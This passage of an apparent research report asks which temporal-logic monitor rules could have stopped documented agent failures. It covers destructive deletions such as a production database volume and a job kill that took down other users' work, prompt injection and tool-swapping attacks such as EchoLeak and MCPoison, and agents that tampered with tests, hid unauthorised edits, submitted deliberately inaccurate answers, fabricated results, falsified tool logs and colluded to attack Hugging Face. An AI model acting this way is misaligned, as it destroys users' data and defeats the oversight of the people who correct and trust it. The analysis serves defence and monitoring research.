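PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched for an access token, found one in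 an unrelated file and sent a single request. Within nine seconds and with no confirmation step, the request deleted the volume, which held the production database.

Crane and Railway disagree on much of the rest. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full powers, that backups sat in the same volume as the data, and that the newest usable backup was three months old. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that narrower tokens existed, although the steps for creating a token made it easy to grant more access than the work required, that Railway also kept backups off site, and that the company recovered all the data. Railway's version of the recovery is probably right, because Crane posted about 30 hours after the deletion and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days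 after it. Both sides agree on the request and the token, which are what matter for a rule.

An approval rule for volume deletions would have been much more likely to prevent the loss here than at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev expected a deletion but was wrong about its target. Crane wasn't expecting any deletion, so a request to approve one would have looked odd straight away. The request would still have shown only an identification number beginning 3d2c42fb, without the word "production", and a busy person might have taken it for a staging volume and approved the deletion. A monitor could look up the volume's environment and include it in the request.

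In the explanation Crane asked for afterwards, the agent quoted an existing instruction never to run destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user explicitly requests them. The literal translation is G(destructive_git → requested). The accident satisfies this formula because deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent applied the instruction to volumes by analogy, but only after the deletion. A formula covers only what its propositions cover, so whoever writes it has to generalise the rule beforehand.

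A competent engineer could have done so. Railway's documentation described the request as permanently deleting the volume and all its data. A Railway employee pointed this out in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a different customer who lost a volume on 13 April. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website.

The request is also easy to recognise, because the agent sent it as a shell command with the word "volumeDelete" in plain text. A script could have hidden that word from a monitor on the customer's machine, so Railway is in a better position to check. Crane similarly concludes that the enforcement has to be in the service, not in instructions to the model. The customer's monitor could instead check the token, with G(use(t) → granted(t)) for every token t, where "granted" means that the owner listed the token for this task. This rule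 doesn't refer to volumes, and it stops the agent from using an unlisted token for any purpose.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs. The service now acts much like an edit automaton, which works here because the reply to a deletion is predictable. The delay also makes the timing test easier to pass, since an alarm raised an hour after the request is still early enough.

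### Lobstar Wilde: a cap in the right unit

Lobstar Wilde is an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet. In February 2026 it tried to send 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to a stranger who told a sad story on the social network X, but it sent a large amount of another token instead. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistake to an amount in the wrong unit. One headline they cite values the transfer at $250,000 and another at $442,000.

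A spending limit needs no memory of earlier steps:

G(transfer → value ≤ $500)

Both estimates are at least 500 times this limit, and small gifts are well below it. People often set such limits on bank cards, so someone could have thought of this one before the accident. The monitor has to check the transfer before the wallet signs it, because the network can't reverse it afterwards.

Checking this proposition requires converting units and looking up a price. A wallet call typically contains a token's name and a whole number in that token's smallest unit, which for SOL is a billionth of a coin, so a limit on the raw number would mean something different for every token. The monitor needs an independent conversion table and an independent price, because if it converted amounts with the agent's own code, it could repeat the agent's mistake. For a thinly traded token, the price itself is unreliable,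 as the gap between the headlines suggests.

A limit relative to the balance avoids both problems:

G(transfer → amount ≤ balance / 20)

The rule blocks any transfer of more than a twentieth of the wallet's holdings in a token, whatever the token is worth. The amount and the balance are in the same unit, so there is no conversion to get wrong. An agent could still empty the wallet through many small transfers, so the owner would also want to cap the daily total, using a counter outside the formula.

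This mistake may be becoming less common. Wang and colleagues reproduced it only with an old, small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-5.6-luna never made it in 60 repeated sessions. A cap is probably still worth having because it takes little effort to add.

### Claude Cowork: every check passed and the files were gone

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a personal computer. A user reported that it destroyed documents while reorganising a folder. It copied the files to a new place and then deleted the originals, as a careful person would. But to save disk space, the Mac had moved the contents of some documents to iCloud, Apple's online storage, so the agent copied only the empty placeholders left on the computer.

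Such files were easier to recognise before macOS Sonoma. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Sonoma has changed iCloud Drive radically* (2023) explains that a placeholder then had its own file name ending in ".icloud", whereas it now looks like the ordinary file even though its data is elsewhere.

The rule that most people would write is "copy and check before deleting":

G(delete(x) → O verified(x)), for every file x,

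where "verified" is true once a program has compared the checksums of the original and the copy and found them equal. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and two files with the same contents have the same one. Here is a simplified run for an ordinary document and for a placeholder.

| Step | Call | Ordinary document | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copy the file | The copy holds the document. | The copy is empty. |
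| 2 | compare checksums | equal | equal |
| 3 | delete the original | The document survives in the copy. | Neither file holds the document. |

The run with the placeholder satisfies the formula at every step, so a monitor would correctly report that the agent followed the rule. But the owner wanted the document to survive, and "the copy equals the original" is only a proxy for that. The proxy works well as long as the original holds the document, but if the original is an empty placeholder, an empty copy also matches it.

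Changing the temporal part of the rule cannot fix this, because "copy", "verified" and "delete" are true at the same steps in both columns. Any formula built from these three propositions therefore gives both runs the same verdict. Wang and colleagues reproduced the loss with both Codex CLI and Claude Code in three sessions out of three. In a later check, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not make the mistake, so a better model can account for something that the rule leaves out.

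The repair is a new proposition:

G(delete(x) → O (verified(x) and local(x)))

"Local" means that the file's data is on the disk. A monitor can check this with `stat`, the standard command for file details, so it can apply the improved rule in time. It is doubtful that anyone would have written that rule beforehand. iCloud's behaviour had been public since 2023, but an engineer listing the dangers of tidying a folder would still have had to think of it. A check that the copy isn't empty is easier to think of, and would have caught these placeholders.

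An owner can also forbid permanent deletion and let the agent move originals to the Trash instead. This rule requires no knowledge of iCloud and would probably have kept the documents recoverable.

A rule could have prevented another Cowork accident because the relevant fact, whether a folder was empty, could be checked in the file system. Futurism reports that the investor Nick Davidov asked the agent to organise his wife's desktop, and its script deleted a photo folder it had mistaken for an empty one. The folder held about 15 years of family pictures, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, and Davidov later recovered them through iCloud. The rule G(remove_folder(x) → empty(x)) would have been enough, and the standard command `rmdir` already enforces it by refusing to remove a folder with anything in it.

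### Verdicts

Timing was the easiest of the four tests, because each accident consisted of a deletion or payment that a monitor could have refused beforehand. The table lists DataTalks.Club and Cowork twice because the obvious rule and the repaired one get different verdicts.

| Accident | Rule | Separates the failure from good runs? | Observable? | In time? | Written before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
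| Replit | G(freeze → not write_production) | yes | at the database, but not from the command | yes | yes |
| OpenClaw | G(discard → ((not stop) S (go_ahead and not stop))) | yes | yes, with a list of read-only mail commands | yes | yes |
| DataTalks.Club | G(destroy → Y((not destroy) S approve)) | barely, as the owner would probably have approved | yes | yes | yes |
| DataTalks.Club | G(delete(x) → O create(x)) | yes | only with Terraform's list of targets | yes | yes |
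| PocketOS | G(volume_delete → Y((not volume_delete) S approve)) | yes | yes, for a request in plain text | yes | yes |
| Lobstar Wilde | G(transfer → value ≤ $500) | yes | only with an independent price and unit | yes | yes |
| Cowork | G(delete(x) → O verified(x)) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cowork | G(delete(x) → O (verified(x) and local(x))) | yes | yes, with `stat` | yes | doubtful |

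## Attacks through untrusted content, tools and requests

Attackers try to get past a monitor, which nobody was doing in the six accidents. The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which somebody writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat (direct injection) or plant them in an email, a web page or a code comment for somebody else's agent to open (indirect injection).

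Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary computers, whose hardware can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which makes it much harder for incoming data to run as code. Developers have tried to teach models a similar separation by marking outside text as data, but persistent attackers have kept getting around it.

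A monitor only has to detect what the agent does as a result of a planted instruction, not the instruction itself. This is easier when the attack leads to a tool call that the user's own task would not have produced. Many attacks lead to such a call, although the most famous one did not.

### EchoLeak: a leak without a "send"

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could get confidential data out of it by sending an employee one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before the researchers published it in June, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, pieced the attack together from public accounts and ran no experiments of their own. It had four steps:

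1. The attacker's email arrives. It reads like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents and follows the instructions in it.
3. Copilot's answer includes a reference to an online image, and the image's web address contains confidential data.
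4. The employee's chat window loads the image automatically. The request for the image delivers the address, and the data in it, to the attacker.

The employee never clicks on anything. Copilot could not send email by itself, so a planted instruction to email the data out would have failed.

| Event | Who or what performs it | Is it a tool call? |
|---|---|---|
| Search emails and files | Copilot | yes |
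| Write the answer | Copilot | no, it is a reply |
| Load the image | the chat window | no |

An owner worried about leaks might write G(send → approved_recipient), but this run satisfies the formula because "send" is never true. No other formula over the tool calls would distinguish this run from one in which Copilot answers the same question honestly, because Copilot makes the same searches in both.

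The owner therefore has to include the reply in the trace. Xiao and colleagues already do this, since they count the model's text output as an action and can test it against patterns. The rule could then be

G(reply → not loads_outside_content)

and a monitor would check each answer before the chat window displays it. Somebody could have written this rule before the attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar leak in ChatGPT's Mac app, published in 2024, which also used an image to carry the data.

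Microsoft had protections of this kind. One filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the chat window loaded images only from approved domains. The attackers' link used a notation that the filter did not recognise, and it pointed to an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. The rules were sensible, but their propositions did not cover every way to send data, as Schneider had warned. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar gap in the coding agent Claude Code. It asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running a simple network diagnostic that could also carry data out. Banning all automatically loaded content is safer than listing forbidden notations, and makes an office assistant only slightly less useful.

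Reddy and Gujral also suggest an earlier check. By default, an answer could draw on internal documents or on email from outside, but not both. If each question starts a new trace, half of this rule is G(read_internal → not O read_external), and the other half swaps the two propositions. The rule would have kept the attacker's email separate from the confidential files. However, an employee would have to make an exception before asking whether a customer's complaint matches the contract, and questions like that are a large part of what such an assistant is for.

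Models have also become harder to fool with this attack. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce EchoLeak with any model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged the planted request as an attack and refused it. In their replications of twelve published injection exploits, five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. These results are encouraging for old attack texts, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until a current model complies.

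### Labels for where a value came from

Suppose an agent does have an email tool, and its user asks it to send the minutes of a meeting to everyone who attended. The calendar entry contains a planted sentence that tells the agent to copy in an outside address. The resulting call is an ordinary email with an ordinary attachment, and nothing about the address looks hostile. But the user never mentioned it, and it came from text that an outsider could write. The rule is

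G(send(x) → not from_untrusted(recipient))

or "the agent never sends a message x to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source". The temporal part could hardly be simpler. All the difficulty is in "from_untrusted", which the monitor cannot compute from the call alone. It needs provenance labels, and there are several ways to get them.

Comparing values is the method that takes the least work. Xiao and colleagues treat an address as untrusted if it, or a domain in it, appears in a tool's output but not in the user's message. Ordinary code can check this, and the check still works if the model adds something around the copied address. It fails if the model rewrites the value so much that nothing matches.

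FIDES, a system that Manuel Costa and colleagues described in 2025, instead keeps labels attached to data as it moves. The model makes this difficult, because if it reads an email and a web page and then writes an address, nobody can tell which source the address came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of everything the model has read. Rewriting text then cannot remove its label. But after the agent has read a single web page, everything it writes counts as untrusted, even an address that the user typed, and the rule blocks all further email. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping some tool results in variables that the main model does not read.

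In CaMeL, also from 2025, a model first turns the user's request into a program. An interpreter then runs the program, attaches a record of permissions to every value and checks each call against a policy. For the minutes, the program would be "read the list of attendees, then email the minutes to each of them". The planted sentence can't add a step, because the program is written before the agent opens the calendar entry. An attacker could still corrupt a value, for instance by editing the list of attendees, and the permission records are meant to catch that. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, against 84% for an agent without the defence. Some loss is probably unavoidable, since agents often have good reason to follow instructions they find along the way, such as those in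 the documentation of a program they have just installed.

Some evidence suggests that labels still work against attackers who adapt. Across the five models Wang and colleagues tested, agents caused no harm in 141 sessions with data-flow tracking, which was sometimes combined with other defences. When the attack was adapted to get around the defence, agents caused harm in 3 of 62 sessions.

Even perfect labels would not make the rule usable as it stands. If the user says "answer Maria's email", Maria's address comes from an email, and the rule blocks the answer. The owner has to allow exceptions:

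G(send(x) → (not from_untrusted(recipient) or endorsed(recipient)))

Here "endorsed" could mean that the address is in the company directory or that the user confirmed it. Each exception makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker another possible way around the rule.

The rule also covers only where a message goes. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's scenarios, a coding agent must upload a status report to an approved service, and a planted instruction gets it to include a password or similar secret. The destination is correct, so a rule about recipients allows the upload. They then tried blocking any upload that contained a complete line from a protected file, but some attacks got past this check by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. A stricter check, which fixed what the upload could contain, stopped the two attacks they tried. It also blocked two harmless reports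 with slightly different formatting until they standardised the text before comparing it. Singh and Srinivasa both work for Suprep AI Labs, and the last two experiments had only 12 and 4 runs. The small samples don't affect the main point, which is that allowing an agent to contact a service doesn't limit what it can send there.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Xiao and colleagues measured how many attacks a rule of this type would stop. They used AgentDojo's published recordings of agents built on 22 models. In these runs, tool outputs such as emails, calendar entries and search results contain an attacker's text, and the agent either falls for it or doesn't. The monitor, ContrAgent, went through each recording call by call. It blocked a call if three things were true:

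- the call would change something outside the agent, for example by sending a message;
- its target came from a tool's output and not from the user;
- the target was not on a list of legitimate targets for the task.

A recording cannot show what the agent would have done after a block, so the attack counted as stopped and the user's task as failed.

Pooled over all models, 18.0% of the attacks succeeded without the monitor and 5.3% with it. For GPT-4o, the monitor reduced the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from 47.7% to 11.1%. Of the tasks the GPT-4o agent had completed without an attack, it failed only one because of the monitor.

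In 82% of the attacks the monitor missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its job, and in others the agent gave the attacker what they wanted in its own reply, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate arguments. In the pooled figure, 180 of every 1,000 attacks succeeded without the monitor and 53 with it. If the same shares apply, about 43 of those 53 involved no malicious call and about 10 involved a harmful one. The monitor would then have stopped roughly 127 of the 137 attacks that needed a malicious call and succeeded without the monitor, or 93%.

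That number is probably too favourable for real deployments. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, so the monitor had the right answer to every task, though no information about the attacks. This mainly makes the false alarm rate of 0.8% look too low. A company without such a list would block many addresses that its agents had looked up for good reasons, and loosening the rule to allow those addresses would let some attacks through again.

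The recordings are also old, and newer models fall for fewer of these attacks, so the monitor would have less to stop. The attacks weren't written to get past this monitor, and an attacker who knew about it would look for harmful calls with legitimate arguments. Xiao and colleagues have a commercial interest, since two of the three are at Sponsio Labs and their monitor began as a version of the company's software for enforcing rules on agents.

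### Harmful calls that fit the task

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public contest that illustrates attacks with legitimate-looking calls. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew which call they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess both.

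An attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. Hiding the attack makes a person less likely to notice it, but doesn't affect a monitor, which checks the agent's tool calls rather than its answer.

In 39 of the 41 scenarios (95%), a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action by comparing the agent's calls with a pattern. This figure doesn't show how often rules could have stopped the attacks, because the organisers wrote each pattern for an attack goal they had chosen themselves. Most such patterns would fail the test that a rule must be written before the incident. The organisers also chose harmful actions that resemble the user's task.

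In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A planted instruction makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A rule can handle this, because checking for urgent emails gives the agent no reason to change any of them, and G(not change_mail) is a natural restriction for the task. An agent that sorts the inbox all day needs a different rule, for instance

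G(mark_read(x) → O listed(x))

which lets it mark an email as read only after it has listed that email for the user. The owner would have to make the agent write its summary before it tidies up.

In another scenario, the user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the planted instruction makes it add a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program. The backdoor and the bug fix are both edits to source files. Evaluating a proposition such as "this edit adds a backdoor" would require a program that understands what the new code does, and no such program is reliable in general. The best available rule is probably G(merge → O review), which requires somebody to review the change before it becomes part of the product. A monitor can enforce this rule, but it relies on the reviewer to find the backdoor.

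According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest it hosts through August 2026, with scenarios about irreversible actions such as stealing or destroying data and making unintended payments. Most of these scenarios involve a specific action that a monitor could block, so they should be better suited to rules than a backdoor is.

### A tool that changed after its approval

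Attackers can also tamper with the agent's tools. Many agents load tools that other people publish, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In the code editor Cursor, a file in the project folder lists each such tool with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve a tool when it first appeared. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (July 2025) reported a flaw they called MCPoison. Cursor tied the approval only to the tool's name, so anyone who could change the shared project could add a harmless tool, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor then ran the new command on the colleague's computer every time the colleague opened the project, without asking again.

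Cursor in effect enforced G(start(name) → O approve(name)), and the attack satisfies this formula. The repaired rule has the same temporal form but pins down what the user approved:

G(start(name, content) → O approve(name, content))

| Step | Event | Approval by name | Approval by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user approves a tool with a harmless command. | – | – |
| 2 | Cursor starts the tool. | allowed | allowed |
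| 3 | A colleague's account replaces the command. | – | – |
| 4 | Cursor starts the tool again. | allowed | blocked until the user approves it again |

The monitor stores a hash of the content, a short fingerprint like the checksums in the Cowork accident, and compares it with the current hash at each start. Wang and colleagues rebuilt a case in which a tool's description changes after approval. The agents caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when tools were approved by name, and in 0 of 16 when approval depended on a hash of the description. Cursor's fix, which came two weeks after the problem was reported, works similarly. Charikov and colleagues found that even an added space now triggers a new approval request.

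The repaired rule passes all four tests, as long as the monitor can observe Cursor starting the tools. Cursor does this when a project opens, before the model has chosen anything, so a monitor that receives only the model's calls would miss the attack. The rule was also easy to think of beforehand, because programmers have long used hashes to check that a software package is still the one they chose.

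A hash detects changes only to what it covers. If an approved command starts a script, the hash has to cover the script too, because somebody could change the script without changing the command. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, the user can hash its description but not its code. Wang and colleagues tested a mail tool that secretly added a recipient to every message, and GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all 30 repeated sessions. The agent's call named only the right recipient, so it satisfied the rule about untrusted recipients. Only a monitor placed after the tool, such as one on the company's own mail server, could have caught the extra address.

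### Harmful requests from the user

Sometimes the user is the attacker. The benchmark AgentHarm tests how agents respond to harmful requests from their users, which Dziemian and colleagues call direct misuse. Provenance labels don't block these requests, because the instructions and the recipient's address both come from the user, a trusted source.

The calls often look innocent as well. Say a user asks an agent to find out where a person works, look up their email address and write to them. A recruiter would need these three calls, and so would a fraudster posing as the person's bank. The two runs differ in the text of the message and in what the user plans to do with the answer. A formula over the names and order of the calls has the same truth value for both runs, and ordinary code can't evaluate the proposition "this message is fraudulent". A limit of, say, 20 such emails a day would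 reduce the damage from mass fraud but wouldn't stop a single well-chosen message.

Rules work much better if the same request is allowed for some users and forbidden for others, and a database holds the difference. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier Gray Swan contest, has a shopping agent whose instructions state that the user is 14 years old. Participants still got it to buy a gun, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in the contest. Some invented new system instructions, some imitated the model's own reasoning, and some pretended that a new session had begun. None of this would affect a monitor with the rule

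G((buy(x) and firearm(x)) → adult(user))

if it takes the user's age from the account and the product category from the shop's catalogue. As in the OpenClaw accident, the relevant fact is then safe outside the conversation. In another scenario, a user talks a medical assistant into opening a different patient's records, and G(open_record(p) → p = authenticated_patient) would block that in the same way.

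This contest separates forbidden actions from forbidden information. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model eventually broke every type of rule. The table shows the success rates and where a monitor would have to check for each type of violation.

| Violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All | Where it shows |
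|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% | in a tool call |
| Confidentiality breaches | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% | in a tool call or the reply |
| Prohibited content, such as malicious code or scams | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% | mostly in the reply |
| Conflicting objectives, such as adopting a harmful goal | 7.0% | – | 7.0% | in either, or in neither |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% | |

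In direct attacks, participants got agents to take forbidden actions about as often as they got them to produce forbidden content. With planted text, they succeeded more than twice as often with actions as with content. This is encouraging for temporal logic rules, because the most successful kind of attack on the list is visible in tool calls, and the agents' policies had already forbidden these actions. Rules are much less suited to forbidden content. A monitor can search a reply for a known password, but it needs another model to recognise a scam or dangerous instructions.

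The rates do not measure what share of all attacks a rule could stop. Each is a success rate within its category, participants chose which scenarios to attack, and the models are from early 2025. A forbidden action may also look the same as a permitted one, as the backdoor does.

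## Failures that turn on what the agent intends

A recruiter and a fraudster can have an agent make the same calls, so a rule that checks only the calls can't distinguish the two uses. The same problem arises when the user is honest but the agent has a different goal, such as getting a passing grade when the user wants working code. This is intent-level misalignment, in which an agent knowingly pursues something other than what its user or developer wants. To apply the concept, it is usually enough to ask what the agent would have done in a different situation, for instance if it had expected nobody to check. This doesn't require settling whether language models have intentions in the human sense.

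### Same trace, same verdict

Suppose two agents review a change to a payment program. Each opens the changed file, runs the tests and replies "no problems found". The change contains a security flaw, which agent A overlooked. Agent B noticed the flaw but didn't report it because that would have delayed a release described as urgent in its instructions.

A monitor's verdict depends only on the trace, so if both agents produce the same trace, any monitor gives them the same verdict. As with the merger memo, a richer logic doesn't help tell them apart.

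Owners often want a monitor that ignores motives. An unapproved deletion destroys the same files whether the agent was careless or malicious, and an agent can't get past such a monitor by giving a good excuse. Ignoring motives is a problem only when the calls look acceptable but the motive makes them bad, as with agent B's silence.

The owner can tell the agents apart in two ways. One is to extend the trace, for example with the reasoning text that many models write before they act, since agent B's reasoning may mention the flaw. The other is to run both agents again without the urgent deadline. If agent B now reports the flaw and agent A still misses it, that is evidence about motive, but a monitor can't make this comparison because it has only one run to check.

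### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, scores each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Overreach has to be knowing, so tool calls alone will rarely be enough to score it.

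Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all the incidents. However, finding an incident in the logs is easier than blocking it beforehand with a rule.

The incidents are not a representative sample. METR chose 18 of them because they were interesting, from more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models, so a company that discloses more contributes more incidents.

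The system card for Claude Mythos Preview supplied 13 of the 44. Anthropic describes incidents there with earlier versions of the model. Three of those incidents show how much depends on when the agent's aim becomes visible.

In one, a researcher asked the agent to end a particular evaluation job. The agent did so in a way that took down all similar jobs, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. The aim of getting the task done at any cost shows in a forbidden act, and the rule is easy to write:

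G(stop(j) → requested(j)), for every job j.

It passes the four tests as long as the monitor can list the jobs a command would stop, similar to the list of targets in the DataTalks.Club accident. This check doesn't require knowing why the agent was careless.

In another incident, the agent found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then took steps to keep the edits out of the project's git history. Without those steps, the edits could pass for a misunderstanding about permissions. A ban on altering the history would catch the concealment, but only after the agent had changed the files. The useful rule again covers the edit itself, G(edit(f) → permitted(f)). Because the agent got past the computer's own permission check, the monitor would need a separate check that the agent can't reach.

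In the remaining incident, the agent was working on an estimation question and came across the exact answer through a method that its instructions prohibited. It did not report this, and worked out its own estimate, reasoning that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. The submission was presumably just a plausible number, and no formula over the calls can distinguish a deliberately inaccurate answer from an honest estimate. If the prohibited method leaves a recognisable call, G(submit → not O prohibited_lookup) would at least stop the agent from submitting anything after using that method, but it would not detect whether the agent had disguised what it knew.

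In some of these episodes, even the reasoning text was ambiguous. Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. Only someone with access to the model's internals can get this evidence, and a matching pattern is weaker evidence than a plain statement of intent.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the agents were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes similar behavior across companies. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to finish it, but METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. This makes the rules easier to write, because shortcuts tend to go around particular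 obstacles, such as a missing permission or a failing test, and an engineer can list many of those in advance.

### An attack by hundreds of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

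Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a flaw in the evaluation. They wanted to know how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. They also knew the attack was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

A rule for a single agent would be

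G(connect(h) → authorised(h)), for every host h,

where "authorised" means that the host is on the list for the task. Every agent that attacked Hugging Face broke this rule in its own trace, so the monitor needn't know about the message board or the motive. It does need the final destination of each request, because an agent can reach one host through another.

The coordination itself is harder to capture. A message that asks for help does no damage, and a single agent's trace may contain only a few such messages and some replies. An owner can merge the traces of all the agents into one and write

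G(read(a, m) → not O write(b, m)), for every message m and any two different agents a and b.

In words, the rule is that no agent reads what another agent wrote. OpenAI intended this isolation, so somebody could have written the rule before the incident. But the monitor has to recognise every channel, and METR found that the agents also communicated through other boards and outside services. Keeping shared services away from the agents is more reliable, and Wang and colleagues recommend it. They rebuilt the first step of the incident with agents whose decryption keys had gone to other agents by mistake. Even when the prompt forbade messaging other agents, 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on the board.

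The agents also had different motives. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers, with some agents in more than one group. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The rule about hosts covers all of these agents, while a rule against "agents that chase their own score" would have described some of them badly.

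The incident also weakens an assumption behind every rule so far, that the trace shows what the agent did. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls so that the record showed one command while another ran. METR saw only small, obvious trials of this technique, aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but it can't rule out subtler cases. A monitor that reads a falsified record can apply its rule correctly and still be wrong about the actual run. Schneider's condition that a program must not alter the monitor's state therefore has to cover the monitor's inputs too. For actions on outside systems, the receiving service or the network can supply a record that the agent doesn't control.

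### Proxy rules and fabricated results

If no proposition captures an agent's aim, the owner can forbid an act that usually goes with it. Suppose an owner wants an agent to fix a bug, and the work counts as finished when the tests pass. Code can't evaluate whether the agent is trying to cheat, but it can check whether the agent edits a test file, so the owner writes G(not edit_tests).

This proxy rule catches a common shortcut. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes METR's finding that models raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, obtaining an existing answer, or exploiting other loopholes. The table shows how the rule handles one example of each.

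| How the agent passes the tests without fixing the bug | Does G(not edit_tests) block it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| It changes a test to accept the wrong output. | yes | running the tests from a fresh copy |
| It finds the reference solution and copies it. | no | a ban on reading that file |
| It adds a special case for exactly the inputs that the tests use. | no | hidden tests with other inputs |

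The special case is an ordinary edit to a source file, so no rule about file names can catch it. The proxy rule also blocks legitimate edits to tests, which have to change when the specification does. Requiring approval for each test edit would allow those changes, but it would interrupt someone each time.

Fabricated results are a harder case, since an agent can produce them entirely through permitted calls. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that lacked a file they needed. In the worst cases, the agent invented a whole document, such as a medical record, saved it under the requested name and then used it as if it were real. A simplified run looks like this:

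| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | download the report | The download fails. |
| 2 | write a file with the report's name | The file now holds invented text. |
| 3 | read the file | The agent gets its own text back. |
| 4 | reply with a summary | The user believes that the report exists. |

A rule can catch this version:

G(write(x) → O downloaded(x)), for every document x that the user asked the agent to fetch.

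The monitor blocks step 2 because the agent never successfully downloaded the report. But the agent could skip the file and put the invented summary directly in its reply.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated values their tools never returned in 14.10% of cases with a typical deployment prompt and in 10.17% with a neutral one. When the tool reported an error, the rate was between 0% and 1.2%, depending on the prompt. When the tool reported success but had withheld the value for lack of permission, the rate was between 30.2% and 46.5%. A rule that forbids a substantive answer after a tool error would therefore miss nearly all the fabrications, as would any other monitor that reads only the status code. Making tools report an error whenever they have no usable value would probably prevent many of them without any monitor.

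Claims about finished work are easier to check if the agent has to make them through a tool. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), a coding agent under pressure to deliver understood that a defect remained, but used limited test results to overstate how much it had completed. If the agent must call "mark_done" to finish, the owner can require

G(mark_done → ((not edit) S full_tests_passed))

so that the whole test suite has passed and the agent has changed nothing since. This also covers agents that rely on a test result from before their latest edit, but it can't reveal a defect that no test covers.

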